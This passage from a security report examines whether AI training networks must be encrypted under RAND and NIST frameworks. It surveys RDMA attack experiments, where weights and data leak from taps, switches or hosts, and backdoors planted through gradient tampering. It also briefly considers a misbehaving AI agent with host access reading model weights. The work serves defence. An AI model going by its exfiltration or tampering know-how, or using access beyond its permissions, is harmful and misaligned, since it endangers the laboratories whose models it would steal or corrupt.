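The levels rest largely on expert opinion. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked experts to estimate each class of attacker's chance of success with each one against an average technology company with basic security. For bribing or persuading an insider, the estimates were at most 20 per cent for OC1 and OC2, 60 to 80 per cent for OC3 and OC4, and more than 80 per cent for OC5. Protection against an attack normally starts at the lowest level where the attacker's chance is above 20 per cent, so protection against bribed staff starts at SL3.

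The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND presents the levels as rough benchmarks, not as a standard or compliance scheme, so saying that a plaintext fabric "complies" with a level means only that it is consistent with the wording.

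### Whether "transport" includes the fabric

The most relevant wording is in SL2: "Plaintext weights are not transported over public or unencrypted channels." Read literally, this prohibits sending plaintext weights over an unencrypted training fabric, even inside a locked building, because it makes no exception for private or guarded cables. SL1 already requires encryption on untrusted networks, so SL2 presumably extends the requirement to trusted ones. RAND also names model training as one of the five environments in which weights need protection.

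RAND probably meant something narrower. SL2 is supposed to stop hackers who make a moderate effort, and RAND explicitly excludes insiders from the threat at this level, so it is unlikely to have written the sentence with a technician tapping a cable in mind. It also describes SL2 as mostly a matter of applying industry best practice thoroughly, and encrypting a training fabric does not seem to have been common practice in 2024. Another SL2 measure is to encrypt network communications by default, and its examples include SSH, HTTPS and encrypted Wi-Fi, which belong to ordinary networks rather than training fabrics.

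The text doesn't define "channel" or say whether moving weights from one accelerator to another counts as transport. The literal reading fits the wording better, but the narrower one is probably closer to what RAND meant. A laboratory that claims SL2 for a cluster with a plaintext fabric should say which reading it relies on.

Even on the literal reading, the rule covers only part of the traffic, because RAND deals only with the theft of weights. Fully sharded training sends weights across the fabric at every step, so it would clearly break the rule on plaintext links. Plain data parallelism and pipeline parallelism send other data at each step. These jobs must still load weights onto every accelerator when they start or recover from a fault, but they may do that over the front-end network. Whether a plaintext fabric complies could therefore depend on the job it is running.

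### What the higher levels add

From SL3 upward, RAND asks for independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It asks for two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. An operator whose only protection against cable taps is a guarded door will find this awkward, because anyone who reaches the cable has already got past the guard. Encryption would add another layer. RAND counts layers across the whole system, not for each link, so an unencrypted fabric doesn't automatically fail, but it makes it harder to defend the claim that the system has enough layers.

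At SL3, RAND also asks for the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a set of US government rules for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. The revision that RAND cites requires encryption during transmission unless alternative physical safeguards protect the data, which seems to permit plaintext in a well-guarded hall. However, RAND says that a stricter measure at a lower level still applies, so an operator can use the exception only if the SL2 encryption measure does not cover the fabric.

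At SL4, RAND asks for controls comparable to FedRAMP's High baseline, which includes encrypting data in transit on internal as well as external networks. This is the part of RAND's scale that most clearly applies to the training fabric, although it is uncertain whether FedRAMP accepts physical protection as an alternative. At SL5, RAND asks for protection equivalent to that for the most sensitive US intelligence, and the rules for such material allow plaintext cabling inside a suitable room. But SL5 includes everything in SL4, so an operator at SL5 must still meet the stricter SL4 rule.

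Each level up to SL4 also requires a higher stage of "zero trust", an approach in which a device is not trusted just because it is on the internal network. RAND measures this with a model from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the model includes encrypting internal traffic. Trusting everything inside the back-end network conflicts with this approach.

### Limits on what leaves the cluster

To prevent theft at the higher levels, RAND relies more on making it physically impossible to send a whole model out than on encryption. At SL4 the weights must stay inside a "protected setup", which can be a single machine or an entire data centre. Hardware, such as low-bandwidth cables, limits how fast data can leave. RAND suggests that the total data leaving each year should be no more than about 5 per cent of the size of the weights, but notes that the right figure needs more research.

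For a one-terabyte model, a limit of 5 per cent a year is 50 gigabytes. One 400-gigabit-per-second link in a training fabric carries that much in a second. The limit therefore can't apply to links between accelerators, so the whole fabric has to be inside the protected setup.

This explains how RAND could treat a cluster as secure without discussing its internal cables in detail. The limit would make stealing the weights through an approved exit take many years, but it would not slow down a recording device on an internal cable. Against such a device, RAND asks for guards, a ban on phones and other devices near the setup, and protection against eavesdropping. Its examples of eavesdropping protection, such as keeping untrusted devices out of the room and keeping equipment away from thin walls shared with outsiders, concern the room rather than the signal on the cable.

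### Confidential computing at SL4

Confidential computing at SL4 would come closer to protecting the fabric itself. RAND attaches three conditions to it:

- The protected hardware must resist physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside that hardware and stay there.
- The hardware must run only audited and signed code, which decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases nothing but its response.

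These conditions suit a finished model that answers requests on one protected device. Training code, however, has to change the weights and exchange data with thousands of other accelerators, and the conditions don't specify how that exchange should work. Sending weights between GPUs in plaintext would still expose them outside the protected hardware, which confidential computing is supposed to prevent. Nvidia's Protected PCIe mode for Hopper leaves NVLink unencrypted, so it is hard to reconcile with SL4.

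The words "when available" weaken the requirement. In 2024 RAND described confidential computing on GPUs as immature and said existing versions did not protect against physical attacks. Blackwell GPUs have since made encrypted NVLink available within a server, so an operator with that hardware would find it harder to argue that no encryption is available there. The argument is stronger for traffic between servers, because the confidential mode that Asad and Grunseid tested blocked the direct path between the GPU and the network card. Suppliers also still exclude physical attacks from the protection they offer. An operator could therefore argue that the kind of confidential computing RAND describes isn't available yet.

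SL4 also covers the equipment that does the encrypting. RAND wants auditors to examine the source code of all hardware used at this level, and calls network cards and GPUs a particularly large gap. A laboratory that moved encryption into its network cards would be trusting firmware it probably can't inspect. That is still better than sending plaintext through the same cards, but encryption alone would not bring the cards up to SL4.

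### SL5 and the unsettled question of training

RAND says that nobody can currently achieve SL5. It expects training to take place on a completely isolated network, with no more than 50 gigabytes of data leaving each month. Staff would inspect every device about once a week for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables. That would take a great deal of work on a large cluster, where repairs are frequent.

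For finished models, RAND proposes a new kind of hardware security module, a sealed device that can use a secret but cannot release it. The module would hold the weights themselves, not just a key to them. RAND knows of no such device, and it leaves open whether and how the modules should synchronise weights across GPUs during training, which is the traffic a training fabric carries.

At the higher levels, convenience is also a weak reason to leave the fabric unencrypted. At SL4 the security team can veto even commercially important decisions about the network, and the organisation is supposed to put security ahead of speed. At SL5 staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. A laboratory aiming for these levels could still argue that encrypting the fabric adds little protection, but it could hardly argue that encryption is too slow or hinders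 debugging.

### The draft SL5 standard

The standard by Thiergart and colleagues is much more specific. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, published it as version 0.1 in March 2026. It aims to give AI laboratories the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The contributors include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, although the draft says that contributing does not imply endorsement. The attacker described in the standard is comparable to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise well ahead of public knowledge.

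The draft requires all work on protected models to take place on a network with no outside connections. Systems that read weights directly, including those used for training, must be in "weight enclaves" within that network. Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and enclaves at different sites may not connect directly. Larger transfers between them must travel on encrypted disks or similar media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make training across several sites infeasible. As a speculative alternative, they mention a form of reinforcement learning in which staff carry the gradients between sites once a day.

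The draft requires accelerators inside an enclave to cryptographically protect all data they send over chip-to-chip interconnects, such as NVLink, UALink and custom fabrics. It applies this rule through SC-8(1), the encryption item in NIST's catalogue of controls. "All data" includes gradients and activations, which RAND's wording on weights does not cover. The protection must both hide the data and detect changes to it, so neither MACsec in integrity-only mode nor masked gradients without authentication tags would qualify.

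#### Whether the rule reaches InfiniBand and Ethernet

The examples do not include InfiniBand or Ethernet. Those networks connect servers through network cards, so an operator could argue that they are not chip-to-chip interconnects and that the rule applies only within a server or rack.

Other parts of the draft largely close this gap. Thiergart and colleagues assume that an attacker may control the host computer, and they require end-to-end encryption as well as encryption on the interconnect. Data must arrive at the accelerator already encrypted. The accelerator then cuts off the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting anything, and it must encrypt its results before restoring that access. Data bound for another rack leaves through a network card attached to the host. If the accelerator has already encrypted that data, only ciphertext reaches the InfiniBand or Ethernet cable.

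The draft is most reasonably read as covering the back-end network in effect, though it doesn't name it. An operator would have a weak defence in arguing that a card using GPUDirect RDMA takes data straight from the accelerator without passing it to the host's memory, because the draft forbids the host from reaching sensitive memory through direct memory access "or other mechanism", and a compromised host may well control its own network card. The draft also requires accelerators to authenticate one another before they exchange data, without relying on their hosts. A later version could remove the doubt by adding InfiniBand and Ethernet to the list.

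Under this reading, not only plaintext but also IPsec, PSP, MACsec and the Ultra Ethernet security sublayer would be inadequate without further protection between the accelerator and the network card. AWS's encryption of its back-end network also appears to fall short, because its Nitro hardware, rather than the accelerator, encrypts the traffic.

The draft would also stop InfiniBand switches from adding gradients in the usual way, since they would receive only ciphertext. Its effect on NVLink switches is less clear because the interconnect rule does not state whether a switch inside the enclave may decrypt data, add it and encrypt the sum.

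#### Encryption as well as guards

US rules for classified cabling generally let an organisation choose between encrypting the data and guarding the cable. Thiergart and colleagues require both. Their enclaves sit in rooms built to the intelligence community's standards, and the accelerators inside still have to encrypt what they send to one another. Enclave traffic that leaves the protected area needs guarded cabling even if it is encrypted.

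The wider SL5 network may connect different sites only through at least two encryption devices in series. The devices must come from different suppliers so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. An operator who accepts this draft can no longer cite physical security as a reason to leave the fabric unencrypted.

Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether accelerators that meet their hardware requirements will be available in time. Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell and Rubin meets some of these requirements, but the draft also requires the accelerator to protect its own memory without depending on the host's processor, and to resist tampering wherever data exists in plaintext. The argument that the hardware can't meet the requirements is therefore stronger at SL5 than at any lower level, but it applies to the requirements as a whole and doesn't justify leaving available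 encryption switched off.

### NIST's guidance for supercomputers and AI data centres

NIST has addressed the subject for supercomputers, which use many of the same networks as AI clusters. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) wrote SP 800-234, an "overlay" that adapts NIST's general catalogue of controls to these machines with extra guidance. Several of them work at US national laboratories with large supercomputers, including Argonne and Los Alamos. The final version came out on 4 May 2026, a year after the draft, according to NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*.

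The overlay starts from NIST's moderate baseline and tailors 60 controls. That baseline includes SC-8(1), according to STIG Viewer, so an organisation that adopts the overlay begins with a requirement to encrypt data in transmission. Guo and colleagues also treat high performance as a fundamental requirement of these systems. They call their guidance "performance-conscious" and let organisations customise it further.

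The general emphasis on performance does not exempt a very fast internal network, though an operator might read it that way. The operator would have to justify leaving out encryption under SC-8 specifically, preferably with measurements from its own cluster. The calculations and benchmarks described earlier suggest that the omission would be easier to justify where encryption would run in software than where the network card has a dedicated cipher.

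Guo and Tomlinson's draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239, is less developed. It analyses threats and gives basic recommendations, and NIST intends to build fuller guidelines on it. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) produced the draft in response to the US government's AI Action Plan, which calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. They accepted comments until 25 September 2026.

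Guo and Tomlinson write that data centres must have security architectures that include end-to-end encryption. This appears in a passage about privacy law and other rules on training data, alongside access management and the monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. The passage does not specify which links the encryption should cover, so the requirement may or may not extend to the training fabric.

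Their description of the fabric itself is mostly about performance. It names NVLink, InfiniBand, RoCE and other technologies, and emphasizes bandwidth, low latency, congestion control and the ability to connect tens of thousands of accelerators. The factors it lists for choosing a technology are cost, consistent performance when customers share a network, and compatibility with existing equipment. Encryption is not on the list, so an operator who used it to buy a network could easily end up with one that cannot encrypt.

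Two other documents may be more definite. An SL3 standard from RAND and a framework from CAISI were on the agenda for a NIST workshop in July 2026, but neither text appears to be public. The SL3 standard would be especially useful, because SL3 is the lowest level meant to stop insiders, and RAND's 2024 scale adds nothing at that level about weights in transport. The new standard could also settle the argument over SL2 by stating whether an "unencrypted channel" includes a cable between two servers in the same guarded room.

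### Whether a plaintext fabric complies

None of these documents binds a private laboratory by itself, but a law, a contract or the laboratory's own safety policy could require it to follow one. The answers below assume that the whole fabric is inside one guarded building and that weights cross it during training.

| Document | Status | Demand that bears on the fabric | Does a plaintext fabric comply? |
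|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL1 | Published benchmark, 2024 | Encrypt weights on untrusted networks | Yes, if the operator can trust the fabric |
| RAND, SL2 | Published benchmark, 2024 | No plaintext weights on public or unencrypted channels | No on a literal reading; the intention is unclear |
| RAND, SL3 | Published benchmark, 2024 | SL2 demands, plus two independent layers of security | Doubtful if physical security is the only protection |
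| RAND, SL4 | Published benchmark, 2024 | Confidential computing when available; controls comparable to FedRAMP High | Probably not |
| RAND, SL5 | Published benchmark, 2024; not yet achievable | SL4 demands, plus complete isolation | Probably not; synchronising weights between sealed modules is an open question |
| RAND's SL3 standard | On a July 2026 agenda; apparently not public | Unknown | Unknown |
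| SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues | Preliminary draft 0.1, March 2026 | Encrypt all data between accelerators, and before the host can reach it | No |
| NIST SP 800-234 by Guo and colleagues | Final, May 2026 | Moderate baseline, which includes encryption in transmission, adapted to supercomputers | Only if the operator can justify an exception |
| NIST SP 800-239 by Guo and Tomlinson | Initial public draft, July 2026 | General call for end-to-end encryption | Unclear |
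| CAISI's framework | On a July 2026 agenda; apparently not public | Unknown | Unknown |

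## Attack experiments and the attackers left unaddressed

Researchers have attacked RDMA networks in laboratories for years and reached data that RDMA's own protections should have kept from them. They didn't steal a model from a training cluster in any of the best-known experiments. But the experiments show what an attacker can do from different positions on the network, and some arithmetic shows how much of a model each position would expose.

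### Experiments on RDMA networks

*RFC 5042* (RFC Editor, 2007), an internet standards document on RDMA security, already had a chapter on attacks that end-to-end security can mitigate. The best-known experiments came later, in *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021), which found that the built-in protections of InfiniBand and RoCE were insufficient against attackers on the network path and on the connected machines. The researchers forged packets to impersonate other senders, accessed memory without permission, and disrupted other users' connections. In slides from the same year, Taranov and colleagues reported ten vulnerabilities and six working attacks.

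RDMA's protections depend mainly on numbers inside each packet, such as a connection number, a sequence number and a memory key. Anyone on the network path can read them, because RoCE sends both headers and data in plaintext. *Bedrock* (Xing, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) summarised why attackers off that path could often guess them. Network cards from Mellanox and Broadcom generated connection numbers and memory keys in predictable patterns, and an attacker could try every possible sequence number in 10 seconds on the Mellanox cards and 23 seconds on the Broadcom ones. *ReDMArk* also found that one or two machines could overload a card and cut other users' read speed by a factor of eight to ten.

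Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) extended these attacks in *NeVerMore*. They tested 31 network cards of five Mellanox and Broadcom models, all of which assigned predictable connection numbers. Their first attacker was a user without administrator rights who shared a network card with the victim. This user could insert packets into the victim's connections on both InfiniBand and RoCE, even if the connection belonged to the operating system. In experiments focused on remote disks, the user gained unauthorised access to the stored data.

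IPsec did not stop this attack. The card used one set of keys for all traffic between two addresses, so it encrypted and authenticated the forged packets like real ones. IPsec stopped most attacks by a second attacker, who had administrator rights on a different machine and could impersonate the victim's machine when IPsec was off. On the InfiniBand test cluster, this attacker could take another machine's address for several seconds before the subnet manager corrected it. The management-packet firewall that Oracle uses might have prevented that step.

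An attacker could also use forged messages to disrupt a connection without reading any data. In one test, false reports of congestion cut a connection's speed from 2,713 megabytes per second to 0.04. In a training job, a single connection that slow could hold up every accelerator in the group. IPsec would block the false reports, but forged disconnect requests got through even with IPsec if the attacker had obtained the connection's secret numbers.

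Some attacks work despite encryption because they use only the attacker's own traffic and don't require reading or forging anyone else's packets. In the *Pythia* experiment (2019), a separate client machine used timing to learn which records a victim was reading over RDMA. In *Noisy Neighbor* (2025), a customer's program on a BlueField-3 card severely slowed other customers' programs on the same card by overloading it with requests.

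### What suppliers and researchers fixed

Researchers have proposed many remedies, but it is unclear how many of them suppliers have adopted. Taranov and colleagues suggested that firmware stop two users on a card from having connections to the same destination, or that packets identify the sender's connection. The second change would alter the protocol. When they contacted suppliers about one user exhausting the card's resources, they learned that Linux already had a feature for limiting each user's share, but few administrators knew about it.

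Xing and colleagues built defences into programmable switches, which checked that each packet had come from the right part of the network. Their system works with existing network cards, but it depends on the switches not being compromised, and they left attacks by a hostile network out of scope. It would therefore help against a malicious customer but not against someone who had taken over a switch.

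In 2025, *RoCE BALBOA* still described RoCE's built-in protections as insufficient and existing connections as easy to hijack. Vendors may have fixed particular flaws in newer cards, but the weaknesses in the basic protocol remain unless the operator adds encryption and authentication.

These experiments apply most directly to clouds where strangers share a network. If a laboratory has a whole cluster to itself, an attacker would first have to take over one of its machines. Weak RDMA protections could then help the attacker reach the memory of the others.

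### How much of the model crosses a cable

An eavesdropper's best opportunity is fully sharded training, which sends the model's weights over the network. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters at two bytes each, or 2 terabytes in total, sharded across all the servers. Each time the accelerators gather the parameters, every server must receive almost all 2 terabytes. A server with eight 400-gigabit ports can receive at most 400 gigabytes a second, so each gather takes at least about five seconds.

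Someone who could read all eight cables of any one server would therefore get nearly the whole model from the incoming traffic in one gathering. The only missing part is the server's own slice, which would be 2 gigabytes with 1,000 servers, and the server sends that out over the same cables.

A tap on a single cable would capture about an eighth of the model, or 250 gigabytes. Waiting for the next gathering might not yield the rest, because communication software often sends the same part of the data through the same port each time. A tap on a switch might capture more or less, depending on the cabling. If all of a server's ports connect to one switch, the complete model passes through it. Many AI clusters instead connect each of a server's eight ports to a different switch, which may limit each switch to an eighth of the model.

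Gathering a trillion parameters twice per step would take at least ten seconds, which is one reason engineers often divide large models in other ways. These methods expose less:

- If the engineers shard the weights only within a rack and keep a copy of the model in each rack, the weights cross the scale-up links but not the back-end network. A tap on a cable between racks would get gradients.
- Under pipeline, tensor and expert parallelism, the weights stay where they are.
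- In a common variation of data parallelism, each accelerator updates part of the weights it shares with the other copies, and then sends them the result. Suppose the trillion-parameter model has 16 pipeline stages, each on one server with eight accelerators. All eight cables of one server would then reveal one stage, or 125 gigabytes. To get the whole model, an eavesdropper would need to read the cables of a server in every stage, 128 cables in all.

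Plain data parallelism sends gradients, which are much less useful than weights for stealing a model. An eavesdropper who had the starting weights and knew exactly how the optimizer worked could in theory apply every update and arrive at the finished model. At 2 terabytes of gradients per step, they would have to capture 200 petabytes over 100,000 steps, and missing some of the updates would make the copy less accurate. An eavesdropper who can do all that probably has an easier way to get the weights.

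A cluster that exposes only slices of the model's weights in an ordinary training step could expose more during less frequent transfers. After a fault, the servers may reload the whole model over the training fabric. In reinforcement learning, the machines that train the model must send its new weights to the machines that generate its answers, possibly over the same network.

### Whether the captured bytes would be usable

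An attacker with a tap must work out which bytes belong to which layer. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) argues that an attacker could usually do this, because standard software stores weights in large, regular blocks and uses them in a predictable order. It cites an earlier experiment that reconstructed a neural network exactly from PCIe packets.

*CloakLM* covers finished models that answer requests and leaves the protection of training to future work. Jain and colleagues consider training less exposed, partly because the parameters keep changing and training runs on a few tightly managed clusters. But changing parameters offer little protection against someone who records a complete gathering of the weights, since the weights at any moment form a working model. A copy taken near the end of training would be almost as valuable as the finished model.

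The plaintext RDMA headers would make the sorting easier. An outsider might still struggle with an unfamiliar model design, though probably not with help from a current or former employee.

### Reading the training text from activations

Activations can reveal the text a model is training on, though they do not reveal its weights directly. Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025), in *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, tested this on GPT2-XL, Bloom-7B1 and LLaMA3-8B, dividing each model into six pipeline stages. They assumed an attacker who ran the third stage as instructed but also trained a separate model to turn the activations it received back into text.

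The reconstructed text was close to the original. Across the models and datasets, it scored from 0.80 to 0.98 on a standard measure of word overlap, where 1 is a perfect match. With GPT2-XL, the attacker recovered 62 per cent of private email addresses exactly.

A tap on the cable into the third stage would receive the same activations as the attacker in this experiment. The victims were fine-tuning public models, so the attacker could practise on the originals. Someone tapping a laboratory's first training run of a new model would have no public version to practise on and would probably get worse results. The risk is greater when a company fine-tunes an open model on confidential documents.

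### Recording the data and getting it out

Two terabytes fit on one pocket-sized solid-state drive, but recording the data fast enough is harder. During a gathering, a server's eight cables deliver 400 gigabytes a second. If each drive could write 10 gigabytes a second, the eavesdropper would need 40 drives, as well as equipment that could read eight 400-gigabit links. At that rate, a full day of recording would produce about 35 petabytes, so the equipment would also have to pick out the right packets.

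An eavesdropper with slower equipment could record part of the model each time the weights are gathered, over many training steps. The resulting copy would mix weights from different steps, which would matter less late in training, when the weights usually change more slowly.

Sending the model out over a network takes time but is not necessarily difficult. Two terabytes would take about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, or 18 days at 10 megabits per second, a speed that an ordinary mobile connection can provide. RAND's suggested limit on outgoing data would not stop someone from using a hidden mobile connection or carrying out a drive.

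These requirements affect some attackers more than others. A transceiver has little room for storage, so a device hidden in one would need another way to send the data out. A network switch can't store terabytes either, but it can copy traffic to another port, so an attacker who controlled one might also need a machine on the network to receive the copy.

### Tampering with gradients

Limits on outgoing data don't prevent tampering, because an attacker can damage or alter a model without recording or removing anything. A device in the middle of the cable or a compromised switch can change traffic, though a passive tap can only copy it. RDMA's checksums catch accidental damage, but they contain no secret, so an attacker can calculate a new checksum for the altered packet.

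In *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023), a hostile pipeline stage reversed the sign of the activations it sent or replaced the values it sent back with random noise. Dai and colleagues think whoever runs the training would very likely detect such crude tampering because it disrupts the model's progress.

Subtler changes are more worrying. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) reported that limited changes to many parameters could disrupt distributed training or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger later. The attack evaded every defence that existed at the time.

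In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on financial conversations across four pipeline stages, and an attacker controlling one stage planted a backdoor. When a harmful prompt included a secret trigger word, the share of safe responses fell from 80 to 6 per cent. The attack had a negligible effect on the model's ordinary performance, so someone watching the usual measurements would have had little reason to suspect it. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60 per cent of prompts.

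This is good evidence that controlling part of a model can be enough to plant a backdoor, but weaker evidence about training fabrics, because the attacker changed the weights of its own stage rather than packets in transit. The attacker also had the original model and knew exactly how the engineers had divided it. An attacker on the network would have to achieve a similar effect by altering gradients, without seeing the rest of the job, and apparently no one has publicly demonstrated this on a large model.

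The effect of tampering also depends on which data the attacker changes. In fully sharded training, each accelerator keeps the correct copy of its own slice of the weights, so altering those weights on their way to another accelerator distorts one calculation. The error can still enter the next update through the gradients. Altering the summed gradients changes the stored weights directly, and the change remains until later training happens to correct it.

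Faulty hardware gives some idea of how noticeable altered gradients would be. Chips sometimes produce wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) studied real faulty machines and found that the errors they added to the gradients in one step were small compared with the gradients. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) found that some such faults looked like harmless noise in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, while others caused sudden rises in the model's error or lasting changes to the weights.

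Altenbernd and Wiesner could limit the damage by detecting suspicious updates and repeating the most recent step. The same check might catch careless tampering, but it is less likely to catch an attacker who knows about it and keeps each change within the normal range.

Operators can also compare the copies of the model that data parallelism keeps. If tampering affects only some of the copies, they will no longer match. But if the gradient sum is changed before it reaches the workers, as a switch that adds gradients could do, every copy will apply the same false update and the copies will still match.

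Authentication is the more reliable defence against tampering in transit. Authentication on each link detects changes made on a cable, but only end-to-end authentication detects changes made inside a switch.

### Which attackers encryption would stop

Slides from Netdev, a conference on Linux networking, list a passive tap, a rogue switch and a co-tenant as threats to unencrypted RDMA traffic. The table adds five attacker positions. It assumes that link and end-to-end encryption both include authentication, and that end-to-end encryption runs between network cards unless the entry mentions the accelerator. The attacker classes are judgements based on the skills and access that RAND describes, from amateurs (OC1) to the top operations of the most capable states (OC5).

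| Position | Theft from a plaintext fabric | Tampering | Does link encryption help? | Does end-to-end encryption help? | Who could plausibly hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable tap | Whatever crosses the cable | No, if the tap is passive | Yes | Yes | OC3 with an insider's help; OC4 and OC5 |
| Implanted transceiver | Whatever crosses the port, if the device can send it out | Yes | Yes, if encryption happens before data reaches the transceiver | Yes | OC4 and OC5 |
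| Compromised switch | Whatever crosses the switch | Yes | No | Yes | OC3 to OC5 |
| Fabric manager | Traffic it can redirect or copy | Yes, through the switches | No | Yes, unless the manager also controls the keys | OC3 to OC5 |
| Co-tenant | Other tenants' data, if isolation fails | Yes, if isolation fails | Little | Yes, if each tenant has separate keys | OC2 to OC5 |
| Compromised host | Everything the host handles | Yes | No | Only if the accelerator encrypts and keeps its keys from the host | OC2 to OC5 |
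| Insider with administrator rights | Depends on the rights | Depends on the rights | Only if the rights exclude switches and hosts | Yes, if the rights exclude hosts and keys | OC3 to OC5 |
| Misbehaving AI agent | Depends on its permissions | Depends on its permissions | Rarely | Yes, if it cannot reach hosts or keys | No fixed class; closest to an OC3 insider |

The fabric manager is easy to overlook because training data does not normally pass through it. On InfiniBand this is the subnet manager, and Ethernet networks often have a similar controller. An attacker who controls the fabric manager can change routes or partitions, and may be able to make a switch copy traffic to another machine. If the same system issued the encryption keys, the attacker could get those as well, so the operator should use a separate system to issue them.

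A co-tenant needs the least access, because anyone who can pay can rent a machine. The *NeVerMore* experiments show why the choice of keys matters. End-to-end encryption with one key for each pair of addresses doesn't separate two tenants who share a card. A separate key for each job should separate them, provided the card stops one tenant from using another's key.

RAND's classes describe human attackers, so an AI agent does not fit them neatly. An agent cannot attach a tap to a cable without a person's help. If a laboratory lets it start or debug training jobs, it can already run code on the hosts, and encrypting the fabric will not stop it from reading the weights there. Encryption would help more if the laboratory used the agent to diagnose network faults, because the agent could then read headers and error counts from the switches without getting access to the model.

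### If the attacker controls a host

Operators have a strong answer to much of this, because anyone who controls a host can already read the weights there. Copying them from memory is easier than tapping a cable and sorting packets, and in fully sharded training almost the entire model passes through every host. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) shows that a malicious add-on to the software that runs a training job can read and alter gradients. Network encryption would not have stopped it, because the add-on works on the data before it is sent.

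This answer is convincing when the attacker has compromised a host, or is an administrator or AI agent with full access to one. It doesn't cover someone who can reach only the cables. A contractor installing cables above the ceiling or between rooms may have no key to the server racks and no password for the machines. Even at an open rack, reading a running server's memory usually requires a login or specialised probes. Jain and colleagues point out that weights remain in plaintext in a GPU's memory even under confidential computing, so a very skilled physical attacker might still get them there, but someone who can tap a cable doesn't necessarily have that skill.

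The answer is also weak against a remote attacker who has taken over a switch. Switches run different software from the hosts, often have different administrators, and may not run the hosts' intrusion-detection tools. An attacker who can't log in to any host could still find a flaw in the switch's software. If the fabric is unencrypted, an attacker who controls the switch can copy the traffic passing through it. End-to-end encryption would force the attacker to break into a host as well.

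Operators might respond that such an attacker would soon reach the hosts too, but this could happen partly because the fabric has no authentication. In *sRDMA*, Taranov and colleagues warned that someone who changes packets carrying program code could make the receiving machine run code of their choice. This would not work on every packet, since most training traffic consists of numbers. But an attacker who controls the wire could take over a host this way, and authenticated encryption would prevent it.

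The answer will also weaken as hosts become more secure. If confidential computing prevents a host's administrator from reading the accelerator's memory, a plaintext link a few metres away may become the easiest place to read the weights.

An operator worried mainly about OC1 and OC2 attackers can reasonably secure the hosts first, because these attackers are more likely to get in through stolen passwords or unpatched software than to tap a fabric inside a guarded building. An operator that wants to stop OC4 or OC5 attackers cannot rely on this reasoning, because they can look for whichever part of the system is unprotected.

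### The public record of theft

There appears to be no publicly known case of anyone stealing model weights through a training fabric or secretly altering gradients on one. The nearest known case is the copying of Google's traffic between data centres, reported in 2013, which involved long-distance fibre and not AI training. Researchers, not criminals or intelligence services, ran the experiments on RDMA and on hostile pipeline stages.

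This kind of theft might leave little evidence. Xing and colleagues note that a server's normal security logs don't record RDMA requests that bypass its processor. A passive tap sends no requests. A laboratory might learn of the theft only when someone else began using its model.
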